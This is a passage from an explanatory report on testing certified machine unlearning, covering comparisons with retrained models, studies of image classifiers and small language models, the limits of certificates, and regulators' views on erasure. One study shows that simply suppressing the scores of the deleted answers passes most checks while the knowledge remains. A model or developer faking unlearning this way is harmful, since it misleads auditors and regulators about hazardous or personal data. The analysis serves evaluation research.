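A cryptographic proof can help with the last three, but it cannot show that a theorem about convex losses applies to a neural network, or that an estimate from ten pairs of models, like Dolgova and Stich's, is high enough.

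### Testing against many retrained models

Without access to the computation, a tester can compare many unlearned models with many retrained ones. Suppose she has ten of each, picks a test in advance, and finds that all ten unlearned models pass and all ten retrained models fail. This is the clearest result she could get. With 95% confidence in each figure, she can conclude that unlearned models pass at least 74% of the time and retrained models at most 26%. The first figure is 2.9 times the second, so she can reject any certificate with an ε below about 1.05 (ignoring a small delta). To reject a certificate with ε = 10, she would need about 66,000 retrained models, all of which fail.

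Confirming a certificate is even harder. To be 95% confident that unlearned models fail in one particular way less than once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without that failure. The definition covers every possible set of outcomes, so no number of such tests can fully confirm that a method meets it.

Each retrained model requires a full training run, which is rarely practical for a large language model, so researchers run these comparisons on small models. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 without one of its classes, and used the differences among them to judge seven unlearning methods, none of which had an epsilon-delta certificate.

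Yong and colleagues compared the networks' internal representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes just before it assigns a label. They scored how similarly two networks arrange the same images, with 1 as a perfect match. On images of the deleted class, retrained models mostly scored between 0.78 and 0.84 against one another. Two of the methods, SCRUB and Selective Synaptic Dampening, never gave the deleted label and kept their accuracy on the other classes, but scored only 0.52 and 0.60 against the retrained models. All seven methods fell outside the retrained models' range. An eleventh retrained model stayed inside it on five of six measures, with an unclear result on the sixth. Yong and colleagues stress that the test can show that a model differs from the retrained ones but cannot rule out a difference that these measures miss.

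The difference had some practical effect. After further training with five images of the deleted class, models produced by Selective Synaptic Dampening recognised at least 90% of new images of that class within 25 to 35 passes. Seven of the ten retrained models needed 44 to 48 passes, and the other three did not reach 90%.

Without retrained models, it is easy to misread what a network's internal representations contain. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, trained a simple classifier on the features inside unlearned networks, a technique known as linear probing. It recognised the supposedly forgotten class well, and they took this as a sign that many methods only disconnect the features from the label. But they also probed a retrained network:

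| Model, with one CIFAR-10 class deleted | Accuracy of the model's own labels on that class | Accuracy of the probe on that class |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 77.4% |
| Random labels | 0.0% | 92.5% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 74.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.1% |

The retrained network had never seen the class, but the features it learned from the other nine classes were enough for a probe to identify it. A probe accuracy of 75% is therefore not evidence of leftover influence, although 92.5% may well be. On CIFAR-100, the probe was more accurate on the retrained network (85.2%) than on the original (75.0%). The methods that Gao and colleagues tested had no certificates either.

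### A test that the retrained model failed

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, ran a controlled study of how researchers judge unlearning in language models. They used nine small models from five families, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and ran the experiment five times with each, for 45 cases. In each case they trained a model further on ordinary text mixed with eight invented facts, four to be forgotten and four to be retained. They repeated the training without the four facts to be forgotten to make a retrained model. Because the facts were invented, the retrained model could not learn them from the rest of the data. They used several methods to produce 820 unlearned models, none of which had an epsilon-delta certificate.

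A common way to judge unlearned models is to measure how closely their predictions match the retrained model's on the same sentences used in training and unlearning. Yang and Yeung tested the models that did well on this measure with paraphrases that no model had trained on. The average loss on the deleted facts was 2.82 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) lower than it would have been for facts the models had never learned, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times higher. The methods had suppressed the wordings they trained on, but the models still had much of the knowledge. They scored well because the measure used only those wordings.

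Yang and Yeung also tried an absolute test, with thresholds fixed in advance and no retrained model for comparison. It had three parts:

1. The model must not know the deleted facts better than similar facts it never learned.
2. Its loss on the retained facts must be at most 0.5 nats.
3. After it learns the deleted facts again, its predictions on other text must return to within 0.5 nats of the original model's.

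Only three of the 820 unlearned models passed. The retrained model passed the first part in 43 of the 45 cases, the second in 11, the third in seven, and all three in one.

The thresholds were the problem. The original model, which had trained on the retained facts and never unlearned anything, met the 0.5-nat limit on them in only four cases. Its median loss was 1.20 nats, because that amount of training had not taught the models the facts any better. The third part was also unrealistic, since training the original model on the deleted facts again moved it too far from its starting point in 31 cases.

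Yang and Yeung then set the limits relative to the retrained model, with a tolerance for how much retraining varies from run to run. Under these limits, 38 unlearned models passed, in 15 of the 45 cases. Most came from the family with the loosest limits, because its retraining varied most. Only four models passed when the strictest family's limits were applied to all. The tolerances are uncertain because they came from three repeated retrainings per family.

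Deliberate suppression could also beat these tests. Yang and Yeung took the original model and lowered its scores for the words in the deleted answers by a fixed amount, leaving all its knowledge in place. In 12 of the 45 cases, this model passed every check that did not involve further training.

The first part of the absolute test fails in a different way when the retained data helps a model answer. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, a retrained model can partly guess the answers from the style of the questions and answers. Its loss was about 0.5 to 2 nats, compared with about 8 for the new questions used as never-learned facts. The test therefore rejected every unlearned model, and would have rejected a perfect one. Yang and Yeung prove a general version of this result. They consider two situations that look identical to a tester who has no retrained model, where the retained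 data implies the deleted fact in only one. No rule based on what she can see will choose correctly in both. The proof does not apply to testers with other kinds of access, such as knowledge of the training process.

### Perturbed inputs and certified methods

Hsu and colleagues' search for altered photographs is unusual in including methods that have certificates. The certified methods were Guo and colleagues' Newton step, two extensions of it to neural networks, and noisy fine-tuning. The other existing methods they compared had no certificate.

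One of the Newton step's extensions recognised altered versions of deleted images more often than a retrained model did. This does not show that a valid certificate failed, because the networks may not satisfy the proofs' assumptions. Hsu and colleagues warn that these frameworks assume a single best model, or a single distribution on which training settles, and may not suit complex models. The minimum disagreement their theorem guarantees is also very small when δ is small. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, it implies that the unlearned and retrained models disagree about an image or a slightly altered copy with a probability of at least about 0.03%.

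Their ordinary accuracy figures are more informative about certificates. A membership inference attack failed on 22.5% of deleted CIFAR-10 images with a retrained model, but on only 3.7% after noisy fine-tuning. If these three-run averages are close to the long-run averages, no certificate that compares this method with plain retraining can be valid at an epsilon below about 1.8. A certificate that compares it with a retrained model given the same noisy fine-tuning could still be valid.

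### What follows from a valid certificate

The table below assumes that the auditor has established everything in the earlier checklist. One row concerns people who did not ask for deletion. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues show in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that a system that perfectly imitates retraining can expose those people's data.

| Conclusion | Does it follow from the certificate alone? | Further premise |
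|---|---|---|
| Over many runs, no outcome is more or less likely than epsilon and delta allow, relative to the comparison model | Yes | None |
| The new model alone reveals little about whether the forget set was in the training data | No | Epsilon and delta are small, and the request did not depend on earlier models |
| No stage of training left any influence of the forget set | No | Unlearning was exact, and the certificate covers pre-training or the pre-training data did not include the forget set |
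| The model can still answer questions about the subject | No | Retrained models can answer them, epsilon is small, and the comparison is with plain retraining |
| This model lacks the hazardous knowledge | No | Separate evidence shows that retrained models lack it, and epsilon is small enough |
| Nobody can restore the knowledge by further training | No | Retrained models withstand the same training, and epsilon is small enough |
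| Someone who kept the old model cannot identify or reconstruct the deleted data | No | The original training was differentially private with a small epsilon, and the new model adds no further leak |
| Deletion does not expose the people still in the data | No | A separate guarantee protects the retained data |

Suppose 2% of retrained models pass a test of whether they can help someone make a weapon. A certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 then limits the unlearned model's chance of passing to 5.4%.

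The developer still has to justify the 2%. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 2% of retrained models pass, she would need to train 149 of them and see every one fail. Nobody will train that many large language models for this, so she would have to rely on a few models trained on filtered data and assume that other runs would turn out much the same. The certificate would then add some assurance that the unlearned model resembles those models and isn't just suppressing knowledge it still contains.

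### How regulators read the duty to erase

Article 17 of the GDPR leaves open what an organisation must do to a trained model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed part of the question in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data by querying it, is insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

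The Board also wrote that if a developer processed personal data unlawfully, an authority can order it to erase part of the training data. If that is not possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, as long as the measure is proportionate.

A certificate does not show that a model is anonymous under the test in the Board's opinion. Even a perfectly retrained model may reveal a person's data if retained documents contain it, and it would then fail the test. The certificate is also no evidence about anyone else's data in the model. But it could be useful evidence in a narrower dispute about whether a developer had removed the influence of particular records.

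In 2020, the UK Information Commissioner's Office recognised in draft guidance that erasing someone's data might not be possible without retraining the model or deleting it altogether. The draft treats retraining as a possible way to comply, but it does not settle whether approximating retraining with a stated epsilon and delta would be enough.

No data protection authority appears to have accepted a retraining-based certificate as fulfilling an erasure request, or to have said what epsilon it would accept. No regulator appears to accept such a certificate as evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge.
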